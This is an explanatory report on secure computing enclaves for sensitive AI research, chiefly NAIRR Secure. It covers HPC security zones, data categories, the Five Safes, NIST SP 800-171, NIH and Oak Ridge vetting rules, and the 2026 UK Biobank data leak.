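# Secure enclaves for sensitive AI research on public computers: NAIRR Secure and its equivalents

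## What a secure research enclave is

A secure research enclave is a controlled computing environment where approved people work on sensitive material under rules on entry, use and export. British researchers usually call it a trusted research environment. Medicine already relies on these enclaves, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) names OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative enclave in the United States among the working examples. Enclaves are harder to provide for AI research because training a large model can take far more processors than a hospital or data archive owns, and the machines with enough processors are often public supercomputers built for open science.

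The United States gives researchers access to such machines through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF says NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects since its pilot began in 2024. NAIRR Secure is the part for research that needs privacy or security protection, which the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) took on together in the pilot.

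Suppose a university team wants to train a model on the records of several thousand hospital patients. Its own servers are too small, so it wins time on a public supercomputer that hundreds of other projects share. Real projects look much like this. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built CITADEL, its security framework for protected data, partly so that health researchers could use its Summit and Frontier supercomputers, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021).

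The team's records can be exposed in four ways. Someone on another project may open the files if the folder was left readable. A team member may copy the records to a laptop, perhaps only to finish some work at home. The trained model, once published, may reproduce details of a single patient for anyone who prompts it in the right way. An administrator of the machine, who has rights over every file on it, may read the records. None of this requires an outside attacker. Removing names first helps less than one might expect. Berkeley Lab's *Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis for Scientific Discovery* notes that anonymizing techniques have failed repeatedly, typically because somebody merged the records with outside information that included names.

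### How a shared supercomputer works

*High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a supercomputer into four zones, for access, storage, computing and management. The researchers first connect to a login node, which faces the outside network, checks who they are and lets them type commands. They bring in the patient records through a data transfer node, which writes them to a parallel file system, a very large and fast store that the login and compute nodes share. Training runs on the compute nodes, which may number from a handful to tens of thousands and often have graphics processors. To use them, the researchers submit a job stating what resources it needs, and a scheduler (a program such as Slurm) queues the job and starts it when nodes become free. Administrators run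 the whole system from the management zone, which ordinary users cannot enter, and their accounts have full rights over the system.

The risk comes from sharing the computer. On a login node, users can see the commands others have issued and the jobs they have submitted. File names alone may reveal sensitive information. Often only file permissions (the settings that determine who may open each file) and the operating system that enforces them keep several hundred strangers out of the team's folder. Compute nodes may also serve several users at once, which makes side-channel attacks possible, in which one program infers another's data from traces such as timing.

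The file system relies on each node's operating system to check permissions, so a rogue machine that connects to the store gains complete control of the data in it. Guo and colleagues warn that "root" access, meaning unrestricted administrator access, on a single compute node may be equivalent to root access on every system in the computing zones, depending on how the center is configured.

An enclave applies strict rules only to the projects that need them. Users would object if a center locked down the whole machine. Guo and colleagues observe that scientists may value security only as long as it does not slow their work, and that most centers spend their resources on speed rather than on security tools. Some methods of increasing speed also weaken protection. For example, nodes that read one another's memory directly may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its safeguards.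 Security tools that work well on office file systems can also take unacceptably long on a center's file systems.

### Which material counts as sensitive

The rules an enclave must satisfy depend on the data it holds. Patients' records fall under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on medical privacy. Separate rules cover the many human genomes that NIH keeps in controlled-access repositories such as dbGaP, which release data only to approved users for approved purposes. Under agreements signed or renewed since January 25, 2025, researchers must keep these genomes, and all data derived from them, on systems that meet the federal security standard NIST SP 800-171, according to UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data*.

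Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a much wider category. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines it as any unclassified information for which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires safeguards or limits on sharing. It includes personally identifiable information.

Export-controlled technical data are plans, code and know-how that the government restricts for defense or foreign policy reasons. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover, among other things, goods with both civil and military uses. Because the rules govern who sees the data, letting a foreign colleague read a file can count as an export even inside an American laboratory.

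Unreleased model weights don't fit neatly under any of these headings. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company may guard them as a trade secret or because others could use the model to do harm. A hospital may guard them because of the data used to train the model. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), a paper on the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, treats private hosting as a basic requirement where institutions tune models on sensitive data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* adds another category, biological data that are useful for training AI but hazardous to publish, and proposes using them in enclaves. The main concern with these data is what someone could do with them, rather than privacy.

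These labels are mostly legal, and a computer that qualifies for one may not qualify for another. The Ohio Supercomputer Center accepts health records, export-controlled projects and NIH genomes in its Protected Data Service but does not take CUI, according to OSC's *Security, Accessibility, and Policies*. It relies on each project's lead researcher to report protected data before they arrive. The University of California, Riverside, built its enclave with defense contracts in mind and directs projects with less sensitive data to other facilities, according to UCR Research Computing's *UCR Secure Research Enclave*.

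Classified information is separate from all of these. The government classifies it under a different executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, and it belongs on separate systems for people with security clearances. Approval to hold CUI does not allow an enclave to hold classified files.

### The Five Safes

Many of the organizations that lend out sensitive data decide on access with a framework called the Five Safes. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the plan from which NAIRR grew, recommended it for the whole program. *The Five Safes*, the framework's own website, breaks the decision into five questions:

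- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data? An enclave might require a data access agreement that binds researchers to work in the public interest.
- Safe people: can the owner trust the users? At Riverside every researcher must attend a training session before receiving credentials.
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves disclose? UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* describes a British research environment that keeps out direct identifiers such as names and dates of birth.
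- Safe settings: does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? The SecureLab in the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* serves this purpose, giving approved researchers controlled access to confidential datasets.
- Safe outputs: do the results give anyone away? A reviewer might hold back a table in which one cell counts a single patient.

An enclave need not score perfectly on each of the Five Safes. *Using the Five Safes* treats projects, people and settings as management questions and data and outputs as statistical ones, and holds that only their combination matters. When anyone can download a file, nobody controls its readers, so nearly all of the safety must come from the data itself. The hospital team is close to the opposite extreme. Its model may need detailed records, and *Beyond Pre-Training* expects some medical projects to bring records that have not been anonymized.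 Vetting, isolation and the checking of results must then compensate for the riskier data.

Two of the team's four mishaps fit the framework poorly. The question about people concerns users, so it mostly overlooks the administrator who looks at the files. The question about outputs concerns statistical results, such as tables, which a reviewer can read in a few minutes. Nobody can check a model for information about a patient by reading through its billions of weights.

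### NIST SP 800-171 and the authorization to operate

NIST SP 800-171 is a list of security requirements in 17 families, from access control and audit to physical protection and the supply chain. For example, the system must log every use of administrator powers. NIST wrote the standard for CUI held by universities, contractors and others outside government, and federal agencies make it binding by writing it into contracts. What compliance requires varies, partly because the standard leaves some values for the agency or the organization to fill in, such as how long an account may lie idle before the system disables it. It also varies by version. Riverside built its enclave to the second revision, while Ohio assessed its shortcomings against the third, which NIST published in May 2024.

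The standard also gives organizations a practical reason to build enclaves. Ross and Pillitteri explain that an organization may isolate the computers that handle CUI in a separate security domain, so that the requirements apply only to those computers and whatever protects them. Riverside does this with an isolated cloud workspace for each project, and charges $135 for setup and $407 a year, plus computing and storage. The San Diego Supercomputer Center took on more work by bringing an entire shared university cluster up to the standard for NIH data, after reviewing controls and data handling across the system (SDSC, 2026).

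An authorization to operate is a decision for which a named official is accountable. NIST's glossary entry *authorization to operate* defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk that comes with it, based on an agreed set of controls. It therefore does not certify that the system is safe. It applies mainly to federal systems and those run on the government's behalf, but data owners may require it elsewhere. The NAIRR Task Force made whoever runs NAIRR Secure's computers responsible for obtaining one where data owners require it.

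### Two things called an enclave

In research, an enclave is an area with a boundary and a common set of rules inside. NIST's glossary uses the word this way in its entry for *security perimeter*, and so does the US Code, which provides for a pilot program of "secure computing enclaves" to help universities protect federally supported research data. Chip engineers use "enclave" to mean something else.

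In engineering, an enclave is a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that keeps data and code unreadable to the machine's operator while they are in use. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) calls it "a secure enclave within a CPU". Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data into memory to compute with it, where an administrator can read it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry body that promotes the technology, describes computation inside protected hardware that can also prove to the data's owner what software it is running.

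A trusted execution environment could keep the administrator from reading the hospital team's patient records. It would not stop a colleague with approved access from taking results home, or determine whether the project is lawful or whether the finished model reveals information about a patient. A research enclave on ordinary hardware addresses those problems, but an administrator with root access can still read the records.

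Even with this hardware, the owner must still trust at least two parties, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium. These are whoever is responsible for the code inside and the maker of the chip. The consortium also acknowledges that researchers have been probing Intel's version of the technology. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* says that even physical attacks on the hardware cannot reach the contents, which is a much stronger claim than that record supports.

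Some research enclaves are now meant to shut out the operator as well, which blurs the distinction between the two senses. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026), on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, uses "secure enclave" for a research environment that is closed to both the host system and its other tenants. CSCS intends to supply encrypted infrastructure without seeing the work that runs on it. Berkeley Lab's project proposes an environment in which even the computing center cannot reach the raw data, partly to reduce the center's own exposure to accusations of negligence or insider attacks.

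## NAIRR Secure from the 2023 plan to the 2026 operations center

NAIRR Secure started as half of a national plan. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up a task force to study whether and how the United States should build a shared AI research resource. The task force had 12 members, drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations. They began work in June 2021 and delivered their plan in January 2023. NSF opened a pilot a year later and funded an operations center in September 2026.

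NAIRR Secure has lagged behind the rest of NAIRR. The pilot offered researchers some protected computing, but there is no public record that the standing secure zone in the 2023 plan ever opened.

### Tiers or a separate layer

At its tenth meeting, on October 21, 2022, the Task Force considered two ways of handling sensitive data. One was a tiered model, in which access would tighten as the data became more sensitive. The other was a fully open NAIRR with a single, separate secure layer. The White House summary of the meeting records no decision between them. Members agreed that the design had to manage users' identities, check compliance, and let secure data move into NAIRR and between its resources.

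Tiers match protection to the data, so a team with mildly sensitive records doesn't have to follow rules meant for defense contracts, but every computing center has to maintain several rulebooks. A single layer is easier to run and audit, but its rules must be strict enough for the most sensitive data it accepts, which is a nuisance for teams with less sensitive data.

The final plan used elements of both. The NAIRR Task Force wanted multiple tiers in the long run but only two zones at the start, NAIRR Open and NAIRR Secure. Each zone would have its own uniform security and access rules. Ease of use would be the priority in NAIRR Open, partly because teachers would use it in classrooms. NAIRR Secure would prioritize protection so that researchers could analyze data that federal agencies cannot publish.

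The Task Force described the secure zone as one or more enclaves that follow a common set of security controls and can meet the legal requirements for CUI, medical records and other protected data. With common controls, a data owner who trusts one center would have less reason to start a new review before letting a project move to another. The plan left the access controls and security architecture for both zones to the Operating Entity, the organization that would run NAIRR from day to day, and gave it six months from its appointment to write them.

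A specialized resource provider would administer the secure zone. The plan uses "resource providers" to mean the supercomputing centers, cloud companies and data repositories that supply what researchers use through NAIRR. The secure provider would be subject to the same oversight as the others, and would also monitor security and keep its projects in compliance with the controls. It would also have to obtain any authorization to operate and bear the expense and delay of getting one, while the Operating Entity would set policy without holding the authorization.

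The Task Force wanted researchers who needed government-controlled resources to go through the existing approval processes, so NAIRR's approval would not override the data owner's. For restricted federal statistics, that meant the Standard Application Process, a single portal for applying to the statistical agencies. The plan also proposed a working group with those agencies to assess a secure node for large-scale AI analysis of government data.

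### The budget and the timetable

The Task Force estimated that NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would go to resource providers, through appropriations to several federal agencies. The Operating Entity would receive $370 million, and outside evaluators $30 million. The budget has no separate line for the secure zone, so it doesn't show how much protected computing the Task Force expected to buy.

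In the plan, the Task Force wrote that an open-data system has dramatically lower overhead and less demanding legal and user agreements than one holding sensitive data. It expected the first release to support only open data, even if the open-data and sensitive-data providers started work on the same day. NAIRR was to open within 21 months of the government launching the program. The secure portal and enclave would mature after that, and vetted users would have access to sensitive data in the finished system.

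The pilot that NSF launched in January 2024 resembled an optional part of the Task Force's plan. The Task Force had suggested running a pilot on existing machines so that researchers would have something to use while the full NAIRR was being built, then winding it down when the full system opened in the second year. NSF's pilot was still running in its third year. It has relied on computers that federal agencies already owned and on in-kind contributions, including $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million in overall support from the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to NSF.

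### What the pilot took on

The Department of Energy (DOE), one of the two agencies leading NAIRR Secure, mainly contributed computing time. It had planned to shut down Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer at the end of 2023 but kept it running through October 2024 to support NAIRR Secure, as DOE (2024) announced on the day the pilot began. Researchers on Summit would have access to the CITADEL framework, which Oak Ridge had developed with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for work on veterans' health records. DOE also added a research project that would use generative AI to write synthetic pathology reports.

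NIH's contribution was mostly data. It offered access to its own computing platforms and biomedical datasets, including controlled-access ones. Several outside partners supported the same effort:

- Datavant, a health data company, pledged $2.6 million in software and staff time, mainly for linking one patient's records across institutions without exposing who the patient is.
- Palantir provided computing hours and support on its platforms at NIH, to help expand a national collection of clinical records.
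- The Regenstrief Institute offered large clinical datasets drawn from ordinary health care.

VA agreed to help identify the health projects that mattered most to veterans and the wider public. Apart from Summit, nearly everything that partners contributed to NAIRR Secure was for health research. The Task Force had planned for all kinds of CUI, but nothing in NSF's list of contributions is aimed at, for example, export-controlled engineering data.

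The pilot's goals were also modest. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own researchers, lists three:

1. Investigate new ways to combine data while preserving privacy and security.
2. Investigate how tools and software could work across both the secure enclaves and NAIRR Open.
3. Identify research and training uses that would inform the design of a future NAIRR Secure.

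As preparatory work, DOE and NIH would gather model examples of enclaves, secure computers and privacy tools, and develop requirements for the later system. Nobody had asked the pilot to deliver a permanent secure zone, so a fair test is whether it produced the requirements. NSF's and DOE's public pages on NAIRR do not mention a finished set.

### What projects did with it

The first round of the pilot gave computing time to 35 projects, including one from Vanderbilt University and Oak Ridge on the misuse of medical images. The team proposed adding invisible noise to more than 2 million MRI and CT scans, according to Vanderbilt University's *Novel approach to safeguard patient data*. A radiologist could still read the scans, but a model trained on them without permission would tend to learn the noise instead of the anatomy, and so would perform badly on clean images. Researchers call such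 altered data "unlearnable examples". The approach is almost the reverse of an enclave, because it tries to protect images that have already left the hospital's control.

The published results are much smaller in scope. *Scale-up Unlearnable Examples Learning with High-Performance Computing* (Zhu, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2025) ran the method on Summit. The author list includes the Vanderbilt researchers who had described the award, so the paper is probably a product of it. The paper tested the method on public photographs of pets and flowers, which do not need a secure enclave, and on MedMNIST, a public set of small medical images. Its main finding was that batch sizes that were too large or too small made performance unstable and affected accuracy. Batch size is the number of images a model processes before each update. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to scale the method up, but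 it shows little about how the method would work on hospital scans.

Oak Ridge's work on synthetic pathology reports is a better test of NAIRR Secure because it starts from real patients' records. A pathology report describes what a specialist saw in a tissue sample, and cancer registries depend on millions of them. Privacy rules prevent most researchers from sharing these reports. If a language model could write realistic reports about patients who do not exist, other teams could train models on those instead. Gounley, who presented the work for Oak Ridge, says it evaluates whether synthetic reports can be faithful and useful while preserving privacy. These aims conflict because the surest way for a model to write a convincing report is to copy a real one, which could reveal a patient's information.

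OpenMined's *One Year In* lists the project among the talks at the pilot's first annual meeting, in February 2025, and describes it as using NAIRR Secure resources. The project is therefore the clearest public example of NAIRR Secure in use. Oak Ridge does not appear to have published results, so it is unknown how well the synthetic reports protect patients.

The same Oak Ridge group had already trained models on real reports, and that work is better documented. Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, describes a collection of about 9 million pathology reports from cancer registries. The group's work with CITADEL produced Path-BigBird, a language model trained from scratch on 2.8 million reports from six registries. When every report counted equally, it scored 80.7 at identifying a tumor's cell type, compared with 79.3 for the model then in production. When every category counted equally, which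 gives rare cancers more weight, the scores were 37.0 and 33.2. The gains are modest, and 37.0 is still low. More important for NAIRR Secure, the group could train on millions of identifiable records using a shared national supercomputer.

However, it did so without NAIRR. Hanson attributes the computing time to DOE's own programs, chiefly the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, a competition for time on DOE supercomputers. The 2022–2023 award, which used CITADEL, provided 150,000 node-hours on Summit and 30,000 on Frontier, Oak Ridge's newer and faster machine. (A node-hour is one compute node running for one hour.) The next year's award provided 140,000 on Frontier. Hanson mentions NAIRR only when discussing BARDI, the group's software for preparing clinical text, which in September 2024 she called ready for NAIRR research.

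Other sensitive-data projects in the pilot used tools from outside partners. OpenMined, a nonprofit, builds software for studying data that stay with their owners. It teaches methods such as federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own records and shares only the model's updates. With OpenMined's support, a project at Concordia University Wisconsin studied student retention using education records that federal law protects. Another project, led from Indiana University, will run small language models inside trusted execution environments to remove identifying details from medical text. NAIRR's reviewers had recently approved the Indiana project when OpenMined's *Two Years In* appeared in early 2026.

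OpenMined's two accounts also give some idea of demand. Most of the proposals it receives involve health data. In a session on data needs at the 2025 meeting, participants estimated the gap between open and non-open data at a factor of ten thousand to a million. They complained that privacy concerns blocked sharing and that there was no standard approach to managing sensitive information. The Task Force had proposed common controls two years earlier. OpenMined has an interest in that diagnosis, since its software is meant to solve the problem. OpenMined also reports that in the program's first year, reviewers rejected proposals without clear recourse and reviews ran late, though it saw significant improvement in the second.

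### The operations center

By September 2025, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams and educators with computing, data and models. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids from organizations to sustain this work, offering a single award of up to $35 million for up to five years.

Limits on the award prevent the center from building a secure enclave or paying somebody else to build one. NSF will not pay the center to buy or operate the hardware on which researchers run their projects, although the center may run supporting equipment. The center also may not hold competitions to choose and fund new resources.

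This division of labor partly follows the 2023 plan. The Task Force did not want its Operating Entity to own NAIRR's computers either, but its plan included $2.25 billion for the providers that would own them, including those in the secure zone. The operations center's award contains no equivalent funding. The plan also proposed $310 million for the Operating Entity over its first five years, almost nine times the center's award.

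NSF asks the center to establish "appropriate security requirements" for the users, partners and resources that interact with NAIRR. It also wants leaders with experience in cybersecurity and research security, and suitable safeguards on the web portal. The program description does not define "appropriate", and it never mentions NAIRR Secure, enclaves, NIST SP 800-171 or an authorization to operate. It mentions secure environments for sensitive data only once, when the introduction describes demonstration projects that NSF was already supporting. A bidder could meet these terms with sensible rules for accounts and partners and do nothing about protected data, though a more ambitious bidder could use the same clause to write the common controls that the Task Force wanted.

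NSF gave the award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), San Diego's September 1 announcement, lists the operations center's duties: coordinating providers, integrating computing and data, building a national portal, supporting and training users, and taking over suitable functions from the pilot. Secure access is not on the list or in NSF's own announcement.

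The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) has direct experience securing a system for sensitive data, having done so for NIH data on its Triton cluster in June 2026. *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) presents that work as support for NIH-funded projects, separate from the center's NAIRR role.

The new center's intentions should become clearer as it meets the solicitation's milestones, though none of them concerns a secure enclave. Three months into the award, the center must give NSF a detailed plan for its first two years. It must take over the pilot's website within 12 months and finish transferring the pilot's other operations, where applicable, within 24. NSF will then review its performance.

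Congress could write NAIRR into law by passing the CREATE AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced in March 2025. According to OpenMined, the new version would also let NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies. Legal permanence would help reassure data owners, who have to judge whether a host will still exist when a long agreement ends, but it would not by itself fund an enclave.

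### What is running at the end of 2026

NSF still lists NAIRR Secure as one of NAIRR's four areas of work, and NIH and DOE lead it. NSF says the area strengthens private and secure AI research by "exploring" protected infrastructure and the benefits of secure environments, which is cautious wording that would suit a study. The table separates what researchers can use from what is only planned.

| Part | Status | What the public record shows |
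|---|---|---|
| Secure zone with common controls | Plan | The Task Force proposed it in 2023; no record of an opening |
| Specialized provider for the zone | Plan | No record of an appointment or of an authorization to operate for the zone |
| NAIRR Secure under DOE and NIH | Pilot | NSF describes it as exploratory |
| Summit with CITADEL for NAIRR users | Pilot | DOE planned it through October 2024 |
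| CITADEL at Oak Ridge | Working service | Oak Ridge expanded its storage in 2025; no record of NAIRR access after Summit |
| San Diego's secure environment for NIH data | Working service | Opened in June 2026, outside NAIRR |

The biggest uncertainty is what happened to NAIRR's users when Summit's extension ran out. Frontier was the obvious successor, since Hanson's group already had time on it through DOE's competition. CITADEL continued, and in December 2025 the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reported that it had expanded Arx2, the file storage that serves the framework.

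No public record shows that NAIRR users could move to Frontier. DOE's NAIRR page lists only two computing resources, Summit and a testbed of AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The testbed is for open scientific research, and the page describes Summit's extra year as support for "open science", although DOE had announced the extension as support for NAIRR Secure. NSF's list of contributions also still includes Summit and omits Frontier. Both lists were out of date by mid-2026, so the omission does not prove that Oak Ridge turned NAIRR projects away, and DOE may have made unadvertised arrangements for individual teams. But a researcher who relied on the public pages would find no DOE supercomputer on which NAIRR currently offers protected time.

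A university team with patient records and a large model to train therefore has to look mostly outside NAIRR's general allocations. It could compete for computing time from DOE and ask to use CITADEL, as the Oak Ridge cancer group did. It could also apply to use NIH's platforms if the data are stored there, or rent space in a university enclave if the model is small enough to fit.

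## How people and projects are vetted

Before researchers can use an enclave, several organizations check them, their project and the university that employs them. Suppose the professor who leads the hospital team wants to add genomes from dbGaP and train the model on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer under CITADEL. Oak Ridge decides whether she can use Frontier, and NIH decides whether she can use the genomes. The two decisions are separate, so she could get time on Frontier but be refused the genomes.

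She also needs a center that accepts such data. NERSC, another DOE supercomputing center, forbids health records, personally identifiable information and export-controlled data.

### Access to the computer

The professor begins by submitting a project request form, which starts a peer review, an export control review and the paperwork for the agreements, according to *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's guide to CITADEL. The guide gives no typical duration for any of these steps.

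Oak Ridge's export control staff read the request to determine whether the project will generate or use sensitive or proprietary data, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* (2021). If they decide that export rules apply, the precautions vary by project. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024) requires the professor, as principal investigator, to keep all work within the approved scope and report any change so that the laboratory can reassess it. The laboratory could therefore reopen the review if she adds a dataset halfway through, but only if she reports it.

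Oak Ridge will not process any accounts for the project until it has her signature on that agreement, according to OLCF's *Documents and Forms*. Each member of her team then applies separately, and she authorizes each application. For some resources, Oak Ridge also verifies a user's identity before activating the token that generates login codes. A staff member can do this in an online meeting, where they also confirm that the applicant has the token. Each account works for only one protected project.

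The laboratory thus relies heavily on the project leader's judgment of her team. Argonne's supercomputing center does too, making project leaders responsible for approving and maintaining their members' accounts, including renewals and the approvals that foreign nationals need (ALCF, 2026).

### Access to the data

NIH has stricter rules on who may request data. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires the applicant to be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, with oversight of everyone else on the request. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and lab technicians cannot apply, but they may work with the data under the applicant's supervision. The applicant must use a university email address, and repositories must reject requests from Gmail addresses.

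The university's signing official must also sign the request, attesting that the professor works there and meets NIH's criteria. This official is usually someone in the sponsored research office with authority to bind the university legally. Nobody may hold two roles on one request, so the professor can't act as her own signing official or IT director. A colleague at another university must file a separate request with exactly the same title and research description, unless both universities sign a single request.

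NIH wants its repositories to connect to its Researcher Auth Service and verify applicants' identities to Identity Assurance Level 2, a NIST grade. Falvella (2026), in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, also mentions the commercial service ID.me and the government's Login.gov. A repository that has not yet made the connection may use the weaker Level 1 with additional checks, such as confirming that the professor and the signing official share an email domain or requiring a digitally signed PDF from the university. Staff may also search the web for the applicant's papers. These checks would probably catch an impostor with a free email account, but would do little to show whether a real professor had bad intentions.

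A data access committee then decides whether to give her access to the genomes. Federal employees conduct the review, relying mainly on a research use statement that describes her objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits any limits on the data's use. These limits often come from what participants consented to. The guidebook's section on the committees gives no deadline for a decision.

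Training requirements vary the most among institutions. NIH does not include a course in its list of credentials for applicants. Oak Ridge has users agree to written rules for sensitive data, while Riverside requires a training session.

NIH's approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, the professor reports her progress, publications, any intellectual property that came from the data, and any violations of the terms. The repository also re-authenticates her and the signing official. When the project ends, she and the university must destroy every copy of the data, except what law or government policy requires them to keep.

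The researcher's approval does not carry over to a new job. She has to close out the project before she leaves, and if she doesn't, her university must notify the committee immediately. To use the genomes again, she has to apply through her new employer.

The terms also forbid her to identify or contact participants, or to sell the data or share it with anyone outside the request. She or her university must report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it and send a detailed written account within three business days of that notice. NIH can cut off access for the professor and her whole university, and can seek a court order.

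### What the university attests

NIH (2024) requires users to attest that their institution complies with NIST SP 800-171. Those who use an outside system should also supply an attestation for it. The professor therefore needs attestations for both Oak Ridge and her campus. Her workstation is also covered if it interacts with the data, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025). Researchers abroad who cannot meet the American standard may use the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead.

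Until this rule took effect in January 2025, SP 800-171 mainly concerned universities with defense or NASA contracts, according to a coalition of academic computing centers (CASC, 2025). Many campuses had little time to prepare. COGR, an association of research universities, asked NIH to postpone the date, according to its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

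NIH kept the date but made the attestation easier to give. A university that falls short may still attest if it has a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing the gaps. *NIST Attestation Language* (2026), from the ABCD Study, a large study of adolescent development, contains the wording that researchers accept, and this wording treats institutions with such plans as compliant. OSC relied on such a plan for its Protected Data Service. An attestation may therefore come from a university that meets every requirement or from one that has only scheduled the work.

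NIH (2024) holds the repositories to a stricter standard, the moderate baseline of NIST SP 800-53, which is the larger catalog from which SP 800-171 comes. The guidebook adds an independent review. NIH therefore has better evidence about security at the repositories than on the systems where researchers use the data. The Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH proactively monitor whether researchers comply with its rules for human genomic data.

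### Which NIH rules are in force

According to *NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026), an internal working group reported in 2021 that NIH's repositories had no unified framework, managed risk inconsistently and communicated little with one another. In September 2025, NIH issued notice NOT-OD-25-159 to standardize them (NIH, 2025). The notice covers NIH-supported repositories that store or provide data for research long term and have federal employees review each request. Jacobs counts more than 40 such repositories.

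A repository that cannot comply may pause access, move its data to a repository that complies, or ask NIH to lift the controls on particular datasets. It may not exempt itself by removing federal employees from its reviews. Some repositories without genomic data now send applicants through dbGaP's request system, which already meets the standards, according to the Federal Register (2026).

The notice originally set deadlines of November 1, 2025, and February 25, 2026. NIH later moved them, and the table uses the revised dates.

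| Rule | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 attestation for controlled-access genomes | January 25, 2025 | In force |
| Bar on institutions in countries of concern | April 4, 2025 | In force |
| Standard access requests and committee review | January 27, 2026 | In force |
| Security standards for all covered repositories and their users | April 1, 2026 | In force |
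| Public listing of approved users and their research | Fall 2026 | Final phase, due by now |
| Controlled-Access Data Policy | None set | Draft; no public record of a final version |

The April 2026 phase matters most to universities because it extended the SP 800-171 attestation from genomic data to all data researchers obtain from the covered repositories, which can include brain scans and clinical records.

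### Nationality, location and remote access

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) bars institutions located in countries of concern, namely China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Oak Ridge restricts access by the person's nationality instead. Its OLCF policy guide denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and prohibits work on the lab's computers on behalf of nationals of those countries.

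These rules can produce opposite results for the same person. An Iranian citizen at a German university passes NIH's location test but cannot have an Oak Ridge account. An American employed by a university in Shanghai fails NIH's test, though Oak Ridge's list of nationalities would not exclude her. Neither list excludes a Chinese citizen at an American university, but he may still need separate approval as a foreign national and may be unable to join an export-controlled project.

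DOE laboratories admit many foreign nationals as remote users. Idaho National Laboratory generally lets them use its supercomputers once its International Access Program approves them, subject to US sanctions, according to INL's *High Performance Computing*. Public figures on how long approval takes are scarce and old. In 2008, NCCS, the center that runs Oak Ridge's supercomputers, told foreign applicants for remote-only access to allow 15 days or more.

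OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warns researchers that foreign nationals could be on the system while sensitive code is running. Oak Ridge relies on technical separation to keep them away from that code. Idaho also restricts who operates its machines. Its system administrators are all US citizens, though citizenship is only a rough guide to whether someone will misuse access to users' files.

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, applies well beyond NIH. Finalized in January 2025 under Executive Order 14117, it restricts transactions that would give countries of concern, or "covered persons" linked to them, access to large sets of Americans' personal data. Covered persons include foreigners who live mainly in those countries or work for certain entities tied to them. For human genomes, the rule applies to data on more than 100 people.

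Under that rule, access includes being able to view data as well as copy them. Giving a login to someone the rule bars could therefore violate it, even if no file can leave the enclave. The rule exempts work done under federal grants and contracts, which leaves agencies such as NIH to set limits for the research they fund.

### When approved users leak data

The clearest recent failure of vetting is at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data from half a million British volunteers. In April 2026 it found some of its records for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. The records came from data it had made available to researchers at three academic institutions. A British minister said three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately, according to The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China*.

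Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank said in *A message to our participants* that it had been told of no sales. The records did not include names. UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and the individuals involved, and took its research platform offline while it added safeguards.

The institutions had passed the usual checks: they were real, had signed a contract and had UK Biobank's approval for access. The contract gave UK Biobank grounds to punish them afterward but did not prevent the leak. UK Biobank already required researchers to work on a restricted cloud platform, but its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that somebody removed the data from that platform. The leak was partly a failure to control what left the enclave, so better vetting would have been only part of the remedy.

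NIH's country rule would have excluded three institutions in China. The British government approved Chinese researchers' access even though MI5, the security service, had raised concerns about it, according to a Guardian report cited in Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026).

The Next Web reported that an investigation in March 2026 found UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A country rule would do less about these leaks, because a researcher anywhere can leave a data file in a folder of code and publish both.

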